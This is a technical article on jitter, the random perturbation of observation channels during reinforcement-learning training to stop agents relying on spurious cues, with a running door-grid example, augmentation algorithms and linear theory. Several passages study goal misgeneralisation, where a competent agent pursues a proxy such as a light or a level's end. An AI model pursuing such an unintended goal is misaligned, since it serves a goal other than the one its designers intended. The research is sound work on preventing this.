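# Random perturbation of observation channels against spurious cues in reinforcement learning

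## Observation channels, markers and random perturbation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In random perturbation of observation channels, or jitter, the trainer randomly alters parts of the agent's input during training but leaves the task unchanged. The aim is to stop the agent from depending on features that merely accompanied reward in training. For example, an agent that has learned to walk towards a light above the right door will fail when someone moves the light. If the light had already been unreliable during training, walking towards it would have been a poor strategy, and training should have favoured a more reliable one.

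### The learning loop

At each step, the environment is in a state, which fully describes the situation. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment gives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) writes the return from step $t$ as $G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a path of $d$ steps, the return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, so shorter paths have higher returns.

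Echchahed and Castro use an observation function to map the true state to what the agent receives, which may be partial or noisy. Rewards and transitions still depend on the state. Jitter depends on this separation, because it lets a trainer alter what the agent receives without altering what earns reward.

Observations are usually divided into channels. A colour image has three colour planes, and a grid encoding has one layer for each kind of object. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a gridworld whose observations have layers for walls, obstacles and the goal, cropped to a window around the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents a stack of 15 × 15 binary grids, with one layer for the maze walls,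 one for the agent's position, and more for the objects in the maze.

### A door with a marker

One such grid has four doors, one arched and three square. Stepping through the arched door earns a reward of 1, stepping through a square door earns nothing, and either one ends the episode. The observation has five channels: walls, the agent's position, the arched door, the square doors, and a marker channel with a single lit cell. A level is one arrangement of walls, doors and starting position. In every training level, the lit cell is at the arched door's position, but it has no effect on the doors or the reward. The designer wants the agent to choose a door by its shape, which is the true cue. The lit cell is a spurious cue, a feature whose link with reward holds in training and may break later.

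Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a closely related example, a maze they call Cheese on a Dish. A mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in most training levels the cheese sits on a dish. The cheese gets one observation channel, while the dish gets six identical ones because the experimenters wanted to push the agent towards learning the dish. The results are therefore relevant to cases where a marker is easy to learn, but they are a poor guide to how often agents learn the marker instead of the goal when the encoding doesn't favour it.

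A spurious cue may not have its own observation channel. In another maze by the same team, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works as well as going to the cheese. There is no corner channel to perturb, because the agent can infer the corner's location from the wall and position channels, which it also needs for navigation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a cue produced by the agent's own movement, in a setting where a system infers the reward from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

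### Why return cannot tell the two policies apart

In the door grid, a policy that walks the shortest path to the arched door and one that walks the shortest path to the light follow the same path on every training level. Both take $d$ steps and collect a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$. A training algorithm that uses only returns therefore has no basis for selecting one over the other, and more training on the same kind of level does not help.

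Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reach the light) is also optimal for the true goal (reach the arch). Such levels never penalise optimal pursuit of the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the true goal. Separating the light from the arch does not always make a level distinguishing. If a wall seals off the arched door, every policy earns zero, so the level is still non-distinguishing.

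A few distinguishing levels may not be enough either. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of training and returns never exceed 1, following the light reduces expected return by at most $\alpha$. With one such level in a hundred, the loss is at most 0.01, which imperfect optimisation can easily miss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as trained. They call this a possibility result, because it does not establish how likely a real learning algorithm is to learn such a policy.

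The agent can also choose from a continuous range of policies, not just two. Suppose it gives each door a score, $w$ times "is arched" plus $(1-w)$ times "is lit", and walks to the door with the highest score. In training the arched door is also the lit one, so it scores $w + (1-w) = 1$ and the square doors score 0, whatever $w$ is. Every weighting from pure shape to pure light therefore produces the same behaviour. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar range of equivalent solutions in a linear control problem. Their observation joins a part that relates to the state in the same way on every level to a part whose relation to the state changes from level to level. On a single level, any mixture of the two with weights summing to one controls the system optimally, but across all levels only the controller that ignores the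 changeable part does. They also proved, for a one-step version of the problem, that gradient descent cannot remove the unwanted component, so a generalisation gap (performance in training minus performance under test conditions) must appear.

So something other than return determines the weighting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to favour proxies based on features that are easier for the network to learn, or proxies that yield reward more often than the intended goal does. A single lit cell may well be easier to learn than the shape of an arch in a camera image. That advantage mostly disappears in a grid encoding where the arch has its own channel, which is presumably why Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six copies of the dish.

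### What jitter changes

Jitter is meant to break the tie in returns. During training, code between the environment and the agent sometimes alters the marker channel by blanking the light, shifting it, or placing it at random. The arched door stays where it is and still gives a reward of 1.

Suppose that in a fraction $q$ of episodes the code places the light on one of the four doors at random and keeps it there until the episode ends. A policy that follows the light then finds the arched door with probability $(1-q) + q/4$. For $q = 0.5$ that is 0.625, compared with 1 for the policy that follows the shape (ignoring discounting). The two policies, previously tied, now differ by 0.375, and ordinary reward-driven training can learn from a difference of that size.

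The argument holds only if the agent can perceive the arch and learn to use it. The trainer must also leave the arch channel usable, because random noise on the true cue weakens the signal that the agent should switch to. Jitter on one channel makes only that channel unreliable. If the arched door were also in the north wall of every training level, an agent could stop using the light and learn to go north instead, with no loss of return.

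Song and colleagues found early evidence that points the same way when they trained agents on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving right. The agents relied heavily on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which changed in step with progress through each level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 reward. When the team covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The experiment used a fixed mask over a cue that people had already identified, so it does not test jitter itself. It shows that making a cue useless in training can improve behaviour elsewhere, though the gain here was modest.

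### Observation, environment and reward

A trainer who wants to stop the agent from following the light can intervene in three places, which are easy to confuse. Wibowo and colleagues offer a way to separate them by factoring one step of interaction into the starting state, the observation given the state, the action, the next state and the reward, each with its own generating mechanism.

Jitter changes the observation mechanism, so the lamp still hangs above the arched door but the marker channel shows it somewhere else. Changing the environment means building levels in which the lamp hangs above a square door. Domain randomisation, which trains an agent across many randomly generated versions of the environment, is a broad form of this second approach, though it helps against the lamp cue only if the generator separates the lamp from the arch.

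The third option is to change the reward, but this has no effect in the door example. If the designer subtracts a point for stepping through a square door, the penalty never applies, because a policy that follows the light never steps through one on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, and they distinguish this failure from reward misspecification, where the designer has rewarded the wrong thing.

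The first two interventions can be hard for the agent to tell apart. In the door grid, the light has no physical effect, so moving the lamp and rewriting the channel produce the same observations and returns. In Cheese on a Dish, they differ because touching the dish ends the episode. If the trainer moves the real dish away from the cheese, a mouse that runs to the dish ends the episode without a reward. If the trainer only rewrites the dish channels, the mouse arrives at an empty cell and can keep searching until the 128-step limit, having lost time and some discounted reward. The same mistake therefore loses less reward under jitter, so the pressure to unlearn it is weaker.

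Changing the environment requires a simulator or some other way to build distinguishing levels, plus a reward that stays reliable in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list both among their assumptions. Jitter requires only access to the agent's input, but like data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of observations, it depends on the right action staying the same after the alteration. This assumption holds by construction for the marker channel but plainly fails for the wall channel.

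### The shifts that an agent may meet

A test-time shift is any difference between the situations or observations of training and those that come afterwards. Seven kinds matter for judging jitter.

| Test-time shift | In the door grid | A policy that follows only the light |
|---|---|---|
| Marker absent | The marker channel is blank | Has nothing to steer by |
| Marker moved | The light sits on a cell chosen without regard to the arch | Walks to wherever the light is |
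| Marker reversed | The light always sits on a square door | Picks a wrong door every time |
| Unfamiliar marker | A new signal replaces the light | Could do anything; training never settled it |
| Sensor noise | Random errors appear in any of the channels | Misreads the light, the walls or its own position |
| Changed visuals | The grid arrives as an image with new colours, lighting or camera angle | May no longer recognise the light |
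| Changed layout | Walls and doors stand in new arrangements | Succeeds if it can navigate and the light is still right |

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The earlier agent that scores doors by $w$ and $1-w$ does this when $w = 0.4$. With the light off, the arched door scores 0.4 and the others 0, so the agent goes to the right door. With the light on a square door, that door scores 0.6, so the agent goes there instead. An evaluation that only switched the light off would miss this failure.

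Measured results are similarly uneven. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published scores on robot-hand tasks for several methods, including an image-based one called PIE-G. PIE-G scored about 24% below its training level under mild colour changes and about 30% below under severe ones. With camera changes, the loss rose from about 17% to 81%. The percentages are approximate because the training scores were digitised from published graphs, but the contrast is far too large to be explained by digitising error.

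They also classify shifts more finely than the table does. New colours that stay fixed throughout an episode belong to the starting state, as does a new layout. A background that moves during the episode belongs to the dynamics. Only the camera and other properties of the sensing belong to the observation mechanism. Jitter therefore often has to prepare an agent for changes in the world, even though it alters the observation. This can work, but training successfully with one kind of change does not show which other kinds the agent will tolerate.

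### Lost competence and the wrong goal

When the light moves and the agent earns nothing, it may have got stuck against a wall or wandered, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability generalisation failure. Or it may have taken an efficient route to a lit square door and stepped through. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. In their best-known case, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and when it was moved, the agent ran skilfully past it to the end.

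They name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. The door grid meets both if the walls change from level to level while the light stays on the arch. In a single fixed maze, the agent might memorise a sequence of moves.

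To measure the distinction, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a path through the environment is if the agent is a goal-seeker with some unknown goal and if it is a "device" that follows an arbitrary rule. They tested this on four kinds of path in a small gridworld, where they knew the type of each path beforehand. The probability of a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. It was also 0.9999 for a fully robust policy, so the measure distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from behaviour without a goal, but the return is needed to show whether the goal was the right one. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice experimenters record where the agent goes. For the door grid, that means logging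 which door the agent enters as well as the return, because the return is zero in either kind of failure.

How a failure is categorized can depend on the test as much as on the agent. A policy that follows only the light seems to pursue the wrong goal when the light moves and seems lost when the light goes out, even though the policy is the same in both tests.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relay a related warning that making skills more robust without correcting the goal could leave matters worse. Jitter could do this if the trainer adds noise to every channel except the marker channel. The resulting agent would cope well with bad sensors and so walk to the wrong door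 more reliably.

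## How the perturbation is built into training

To add jitter to training, a trainer has to choose an operator (a rule for altering a channel), how long each random draw lasts, and where in the training loop the altered observation goes. The published algorithms differ on all three. Most of them closely resemble channel jitter but alter a whole image or a whole vector of sensor readings at once, and none of them alters a marker channel by itself, which the door grid makes possible.

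### The operators

Write $o$ for the clean observation, $o_c$ for its channel $c$, and $\tilde{o}$ and $\tilde{o}_c$ for the altered versions.

| Operator | Formula | What survives in the door grid |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | $\tilde{o}_c = o_c + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | The lit cell still stands out if $\sigma$ is small |
| Random amplitude scaling | $\tilde{o}_c = z\,o_c$, with $z \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[\alpha, \beta]$ | The light's position; only its brightness changes |
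| Colour jitter | Convert the image to hue, saturation and value, add noise to each, convert back | The shape and position of both the arch and the light |
| Channel dropout | $\tilde{o}_c = b_c\,o_c$, where $b_c$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and otherwise 0 | The light is on the arch or absent, never on a wrong door |
| Channel permutation | $\tilde{o}_c = o_{\pi(c)}$, with $\pi$ a random reordering | The content of every layer, but not which layer is which |
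| Random convolution | $\tilde{o} = \phi * o$, with random weights $\phi$ | Roughly where everything is; layers and textures blend |
| Redraw | $\tilde{o}_c = u$, with $u$ drawn without regard to the state | Nothing about the arch in the marker channel; all other channels |

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied Gaussian noise and amplitude scaling to sensor readings such as joint positions and velocities. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) offered both as wrappers, code that sits between the environment and the agent.

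The effect of Gaussian noise depends on $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the lit cell has a value of about 1 and the dark cells stay close to 0. At $\sigma = 1$, the value Laskin and colleagues used, about 36 of the 224 dark cells in a 15 × 15 layer have values above 1 in each draw. Even then, the agent only has to compare the four cells that contain doors.

For amplitude scaling, Laskin and colleagues drew factors from ranges that start at 0.6 or 0.8 and end at 1.2 or 1.4. They tried one factor for the whole input and a separate factor for each reading. The single factor did better on most of their tasks, and they suggest this is because separate factors change the readings relative to one another. Neither version can move the light in the door grid, because scaling leaves zero readings at zero.

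Khraishi and Okhrati's dropout wrapper zeroes individual entries of the observation, while the version in the table switches off a whole channel. Switching off the marker channel trains the agent to handle a missing light but not a misplaced one, because an agent can follow the light whenever it is on and use the arch when it is off without losing any return during training.

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark for learning from images, combines channel permutation with conversion to greyscale. Shuffling an image's colour planes changes its colours but not its shapes. In the door grid, the arch layer and the marker layer are identical on every training level, so swapping them has no effect. Shuffling all five layers mainly adds the task of working out which layer shows the walls.

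Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, introduced random convolution, which passes the image through a single convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 kernel and an output the same size as its input. The layer's weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and scale $\sqrt{2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. Each output channel is a random weighted sum of all the input channels over a small neighbourhood. This strongly disturbs colour and texture, but the light and the arch still overlap in the image.

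Random crops and translations have the same limitation. Laskin and colleagues found them the most useful operators for learning control tasks quickly, but they shift the whole picture, so the light moves with the arch. Redraw is the operator in the table designed to put the light on a wrong door, and to use it the trainer must know which channel contains the light.

### How long a draw lasts

A randomly drawn perturbation can last for one step, one episode or one round of training. Laskin and colleagues give their agents several consecutive frames stacked together, so that the network can infer how fast things move. Objects would seem to jump if each frame had its own random shift, so they use one draw for the whole stack. With the algorithm PPO, they also keep the same draw across time. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* makes a separate draw for each stored transition, so two moments from one episode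 may have different colours.

The choice of when to perturb the cue affects what an agent with memory can work out. If the trainer leaves half of the episodes clean and redraws the light at every step in the other half, the light stays still only in clean episodes. The agent can then follow a steady light and switch to the arch when the light moves, without losing reward. If the trainer instead decides at random on each step whether to redraw, with a probability of one half, the light appears on the arched door in 62.5% of steps and on each of the other doors in 12.5%. An agent that keeps count can soon tell from the light where the arch is.

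Drawing the perturbation once per episode blocks both routes, because a misplaced light is then as steady as a genuine one. It also resembles the test-time shift more closely if the concern is a lamp hung over the wrong door. Redrawing it at every step suits sensor noise, which varies from reading to reading.

### Where the altered observation enters

Most training loops repeat four steps:

1. The agent receives an observation and picks an action.
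2. The code stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.
3. The training algorithm takes a batch of stored steps and estimates how good each action was.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to make good actions more likely.

The trainer can alter the observation in step 1, at acting time. The gap of 0.375 between the two policies in the earlier example depends on this arrangement, because it is a gap in actual returns. Khraishi and Okhrati used wrappers that work at acting time and perturb each step with probability $p$, the noise rate. They tried six values of $p$ from 0.01 to 1.

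Alternatively, the agent acts on clean observations and the code alters only the stored copies in step 3. The light is always on the arch while the agent is walking, so following it never lowers the agent's return. Training still discourages reliance on the light because the altered observations don't match the stored actions. For example, a step east, towards the arch, was rewarded, but the altered observation shows the light in the west. The update makes walking east more likely given that observation, whereas a policy that follows the light would walk west.

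Another option is to compute the usual loss on clean observations and add a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions of each observation. A policy can't learn the task from this penalty alone, since a policy that ignores its input completely has a penalty of zero.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "implicit regularisation" for training directly on altered data and "explicit regularisation" for adding penalties.

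### RAD, DrAC and the PPO ratio

Laskin and colleagues' method, RAD, is the simplest of the algorithms. It alters a batch of stored observations and passes them to an otherwise unchanged learning algorithm. They combined it with SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), though altering the observations causes a problem with PPO.

PPO trains a policy network and a second network that estimates the value of an observation, meaning the return to expect from there. The agent collects data with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then makes many updates on the same data. For example, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made three passes over each round of data in eight batches, or 24 updates. The policy drifts away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ along the way, so PPO weights each stored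 action by a ratio of new to old probability:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

PPO then maximises the average of $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ far from 1. At the first update the policy has not changed yet, so $\rho$ should be exactly 1.

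If the code alters observations only in the update, the ratio becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{o}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$. Raileanu and colleagues point out that this no longer estimates the right quantity, because nothing keeps the two probabilities close. For example, an agent that follows the light stands at a fork, with both the arch and the light to the east, and goes east with probability 0.9. When the code moves the light to the west, the same network gives east a probability of 0.1. The ratio for a stored step east is then 0.11 before any learning has happened, so a good step counts for about a ninth of what it should in the situation where the agent most needs correcting. The ratio for a stored step west is 9, so a bad step counts nine times as much as it should. In other cases, clipping removes the gradient altogether.

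The ratio starts at 1 again if the altered observation is used in both the numerator and the denominator, but Raileanu and colleagues reject this too, because the agent chose its action after seeing $o$, so the denominator must be the probability of that action given $o$.

They also showed the damage in practice on three games from Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, where RAD with greyscale or random convolution did much worse than plain PPO. RAD still beat plain PPO on average across the suite when it used the best operator for each game.

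The problem disappears if the code alters the observation before the agent acts and stores the altered version. Both probabilities then refer to the same $\tilde{o}$, and the agent chose its action from the distribution for that observation. Raileanu and colleagues assume that an agent can only interact through clean observations, because rewards and transitions are not defined for altered ones. That holds if altering the observation counts as changing the state. Jitter changes only the observation, so an agent acting on jittered observations faces the same task with more noise.

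Raileanu and colleagues' own solution, DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), leaves the PPO objective on clean observations and adds two consistency terms. The policy term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the action probabilities for the clean and altered observations:

$$G_\pi = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{o})}$$

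The value term is the squared difference between the two value estimates:

$$G_V = \big(V(o) - V(\tilde{o})\big)^2$$

The objective is $J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r (G_\pi + G_V)$. They tried six weights from 0.0001 to 1 and chose $\alpha_r = 0.1$. For the agent at the fork, whose action probabilities flip from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 when the light moves, the policy term $G_\pi$ is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. It falls to zero once moving the light no longer changes these probabilities. In their implementation, the gradient flows only through the outputs for the altered observation $\tilde{o}$, so the outputs for the original observation are a fixed target. The code draws a new perturbation for every observation in a batch, and the PPO ratio does not use $\tilde{o}$.

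### Network randomisation

Lee and colleagues place their random convolution in front of the policy network and draw new weights at every training iteration. With probability 0.1 they use a kernel that leaves the image unchanged, because training only on randomised images can make learning harder. The policy loss takes the randomised image as its input. They add a feature-matching loss,

$$L_{\text{FM}} = \lVert h(\tilde{o}) - h(o) \rVert^2,$$

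where $h$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and give it a weight of 0.002.

DrAC compares the network's final outputs, while feature matching compares the features computed just before them. Feature matching is stricter, because two observations can lead to the same action through different features. In the door grid, combining feature matching with a redraw of the marker channel would push the network to stop encoding the light's position in those features. Combining it with random convolution alone would not, because the light and the arch stay in the same place.

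At test time, Lee and colleagues also pass each observation through ten random kernels and average the resulting action probabilities, which makes the agent's behaviour depend less on any one kernel. Several of their experiments used PPO, whose probability ratio remains valid if the kernel used to collect data is also used for the updates on those data.

### DrQ, SVEA and unstable targets

SAC belongs to a different family of algorithms, which learn a function $Q(o, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. They keep past experience in a store called a replay buffer and train $Q$ towards a target, which in its basic form is

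$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tgt}}(o', a').$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation and $Q_{\text{tgt}}$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. The target therefore contains the network's own estimate, so errors in the estimate feed back into training.

RAD alters both $o$ and $o'$, which makes the target random. Suppose an agent that follows the light is next to the arched door. Its estimate is 0.9 if the light is on that door and 0.5 if the light is on any other. With a clean $o'$, the estimate is 0.9 every time. If the code redraws the light among the four doors, the estimate for the same stored step has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.17.

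DrQ reduces the randomness by averaging. According to Ma and colleagues, it makes $K$ altered copies of the next observation and averages the resulting estimates to form the target. It also makes $M$ altered copies of the current observation and averages the loss over them. RAD is the case where $K$ and $M$ are both 1. With $K = 2$, the standard deviation in the example falls to about 0.12, but the mean stays at 0.6. More copies won't fix the error in the mean, which goes away only as $Q$ stops depending on the light.

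Hansen, Su and Wang, in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, presented in 2021 an algorithm called SVEA that computes the target from the clean next observation only. It then trains $Q$ towards that target from both versions of the current observation:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(o, a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\tilde{o}, a) - y\big)^2$$

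The clean half addresses a second problem. When the network can't fit the altered observations well, they dominate the gradient and make its estimates worse for clean observations too.

Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ under six operators on five simulated control tasks. SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA by raising $K$ and $M$, but then took about six times as long to run. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, adding random convolution cut DrQ's success rate in training from 76% to 13%, while SVEA reached 72% with the same operator. These figures show whether the agent can learn at all under strong alteration, but not which cue it learns.

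SVEA has a weakness as a remedy for spurious cues because it trains the policy only on clean observations and relies on the policy sharing its early layers with $Q$. In the door grid, redrawing the light would push $Q$ to ignore it. But if the shared layers still pass on the light's position, the policy can still use it, because the light and the arch always agree on clean data. It is therefore worth checking the policy separately when using SVEA against a marker.

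### Channel jitter with PPO

The following pseudocode redraws the marker channel at acting time, with one draw per episode:

```
m = marker channel;  q = share of episodes to jitter

repeat:
    for each episode:
        jitter = (random() < q)
        cell   = random choice of one door cell
        o = env.reset()
        until the episode ends:
            x = copy(o)
            if jitter:
                x[m] = 0
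                x[m][cell] = 1
            choose a from policy_old(. | x)
            p_old = policy_old(a | x)
            o, r = env.step(a)          # same state, dynamics, reward
            store (x, a, r, p_old)

    compute advantages A and value targets from the stored data
    for each batch, over several passes:
        ratio = policy(a | x) / p_old
        gain  = mean(min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A))
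        update the networks to raise gain and reduce the value error
```

The line that stores `x` is important because storing `o` instead, or making a new draw during the update, would give the ratio the fault that Raileanu and colleagues describe. In many implementations an episode can continue from one round of data collection into the next, so the code has to keep each episode's draw until the episode ends.

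Moving the choice of `cell` inside the inner loop gives a fresh draw at every step. In the DrAC version, the agent acts on `o` and the code stores `o`. The update then creates `x` and subtracts $\alpha_r(G_\pi + G_V)$ from `gain`. This version also works with recordings of the agent's behaviour on clean levels, but the perturbation then has no direct effect on return. With `q` set to 1, the agent never trains with a reliable light. Lower values make early learning easier but leave the light partly informative.

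### What later work uses

All of these algorithms date from 2019 to 2021, and papers from 2024 and 2025 still use or describe them in much the same form. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* combines RAD with SAC. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DrAC as PPO with the same two penalties added. In their 2025 survey, Echchahed and Castro list augmentation among six families of methods for learning state representations. They note that it improves efficiency and generalisation by teaching the agent to disregard certain transformations, rather than learning a representation directly.

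The best operator varies from task to task, so researchers have also tried to automate the choice. Raileanu and colleagues built a version of DrAC that picks among eight image operators during training and favours those followed by high recent returns. This makes sense if the aim is to learn the training task well, but in the door grid the agent earns the same return on clean levels whether it follows the light or the arch. The selector would therefore favour whichever operator makes learning easiest, quite possibly one that doesn't alter the light.

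Ma and colleagues describe two methods that choose regions of the image instead. TLDA measures how much altering each region changes the agent's output, and leaves the most sensitive regions unaltered. If the agent already follows the light, the most sensitive region is the light, so TLDA would protect the cue that the trainer wants to disrupt. EXPAND perturbs only the regions that a person has not marked as relevant. That would work in the door grid if the person knows the light is irrelevant.

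## What theory says jitter can and cannot remove

Adding noise to an input makes a learner rely on it less. The size of this effect depends on how clearly the learner observes the true cue and whether the spurious cue also reaches it through other channels. Most of the mathematics comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a known target, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

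### Noise as a penalty on a weight

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, used "jitter" to mean random noise on a network's inputs and called it a common way to improve generalisation. They noted that jitter blurs the learned function, because the network fits an average of the target over nearby inputs. Training also needs many more presentations of the data so that the noise averages out.

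Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this noise acts like an extra penalty in the training objective. The linear case is the simplest. Suppose a model predicts a target $y$ as a weighted sum of its inputs, and training minimises the squared error. Now add noise $\xi_i$ to each input, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, independent of everything else. The expected error becomes

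$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \sum_i w_i (x_i + \xi_i)\big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \sum_i w_i x_i\big)^2\Big] + \sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the error on clean inputs plus a penalty on each squared weight, proportional to the variance of the noise on that input. Bishop gave every input the same noise variance. Channel jitter adds high-variance noise to the marker and none to the other channels, so it penalizes only the marker's weight.

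For a general network, Bishop's penalty applies to the squared slope of the output with respect to each input, averaged over the data. This holds only for small noise, because the derivation drops higher-order terms. A linear model has no such terms, so its equation is exact at any noise level. Bishop's result describes faint sensor noise well but a redraw poorly, because moving a light from one door to another flips cells between 0 and 1, which is a large change.

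### Two cues in a linear model

The following example is an illustration, not a result about deep agents. The target $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true cue equals $y$ plus noise of variance $t$, which stands for how hard the arch is to see. The marker equals $y$ exactly, and the trainer adds jitter of variance $s$. With weights $w_T$ on the true cue and $w_M$ on the marker, the expected squared error is

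$$L = (1 - w_T - w_M)^2 + t\,w_T^2 + s\,w_M^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $1 - w_T - w_M = t\,w_T = s\,w_M$, and hence

$$w_T = \frac{s}{s+t+st}, \qquad w_M = \frac{t}{s+t+st}.$$

At test time the trainer switches off the jitter, and the marker may be missing (an input of 0) or reversed (an input of $-y$). The table shows the average output when $y = 1$, so a positive number is correct.

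| Training condition | $w_T$ | $w_M$ | Marker missing | Marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter, $t = 0.25$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brightness scaled by a factor from 0.6 to 1.4, $t = 0.25$ | 0.17 | 0.79 | +0.17 | −0.62 |
| Jitter $s = 1$, $t = 0.25$ | 0.67 | 0.17 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Jitter $s = 1$, $t = 4$ | 0.11 | 0.44 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Unlimited jitter, $t = 0.25$ | 0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

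The scaling row uses the widest range that Laskin and colleagues tried, a uniform factor between 0.6 and 1.4. The variance of this factor is only about 0.05, so the marker keeps most of its weight.

With a reversed marker, the output is $(s-t)/(s+t+st)$, which is positive only if $s$ exceeds $t$, meaning the jitter must be noisier than the true cue. The same jitter works at $t = 0.25$ and fails at $t = 4$ because even a noisy marker is useful when the true cue is hard to see. A trainer who doesn't know how well the agent can see the arch therefore can't know how much jitter is enough. With a missing marker, the output is positive for any amount of jitter, so every jittered row in the table would pass a test that only removes the marker.

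If the true cue is perfectly clear ($t = 0$), any amount of jitter makes zero the best weight for the marker. But when the jitter is weak, using the marker adds little error. A model that splits its weight equally between the cues has an excess error of $s/4$, or 0.0025 for $s = 0.01$, and training may well stop before removing that error.

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) derives nearly the same weights for a model in which the noise on the true cue's side falls on the target instead. The best share for the true cue is the marker's noise variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variance is 1 on the marker's side and 0.25 on the true cue's side, the true cue gets a weight of 0.8 and the marker 0.2, the same four-to-one ratio as in the table. The paper also analyzes retraining only the last layer of a two-layer linear network on data where the marker is useless.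 If the marker is the noisier cue, the error after enough training comes within a factor of 1.25 of the best possible for these variances. If the true cue is noisier, that guarantee fails, and the error can be far above the best possible. Jitter can move a problem from the second case to the first, though these proofs assume unlimited data. *NeuronTune* (2025) uses a similar model but sets the noise on the true cue's side far above the noise on the spurious one, so that the model learns the spurious attribute.

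A model may give a marker no weight even without jitter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model in which the true cue causes the target, while the marker is correlated with the target only through a shared cause. If the true cue is observed without noise, the marker gets zero weight, so jittering the marker changes nothing. Noise on the true cue gives the marker weight. With all coefficients and variances in the paper's formulas set to 1, noise of variance 1 on the true cue lowers that cue's weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the marker's from 0 to 0.2. Noise of variance 3 makes both weights 0.33.

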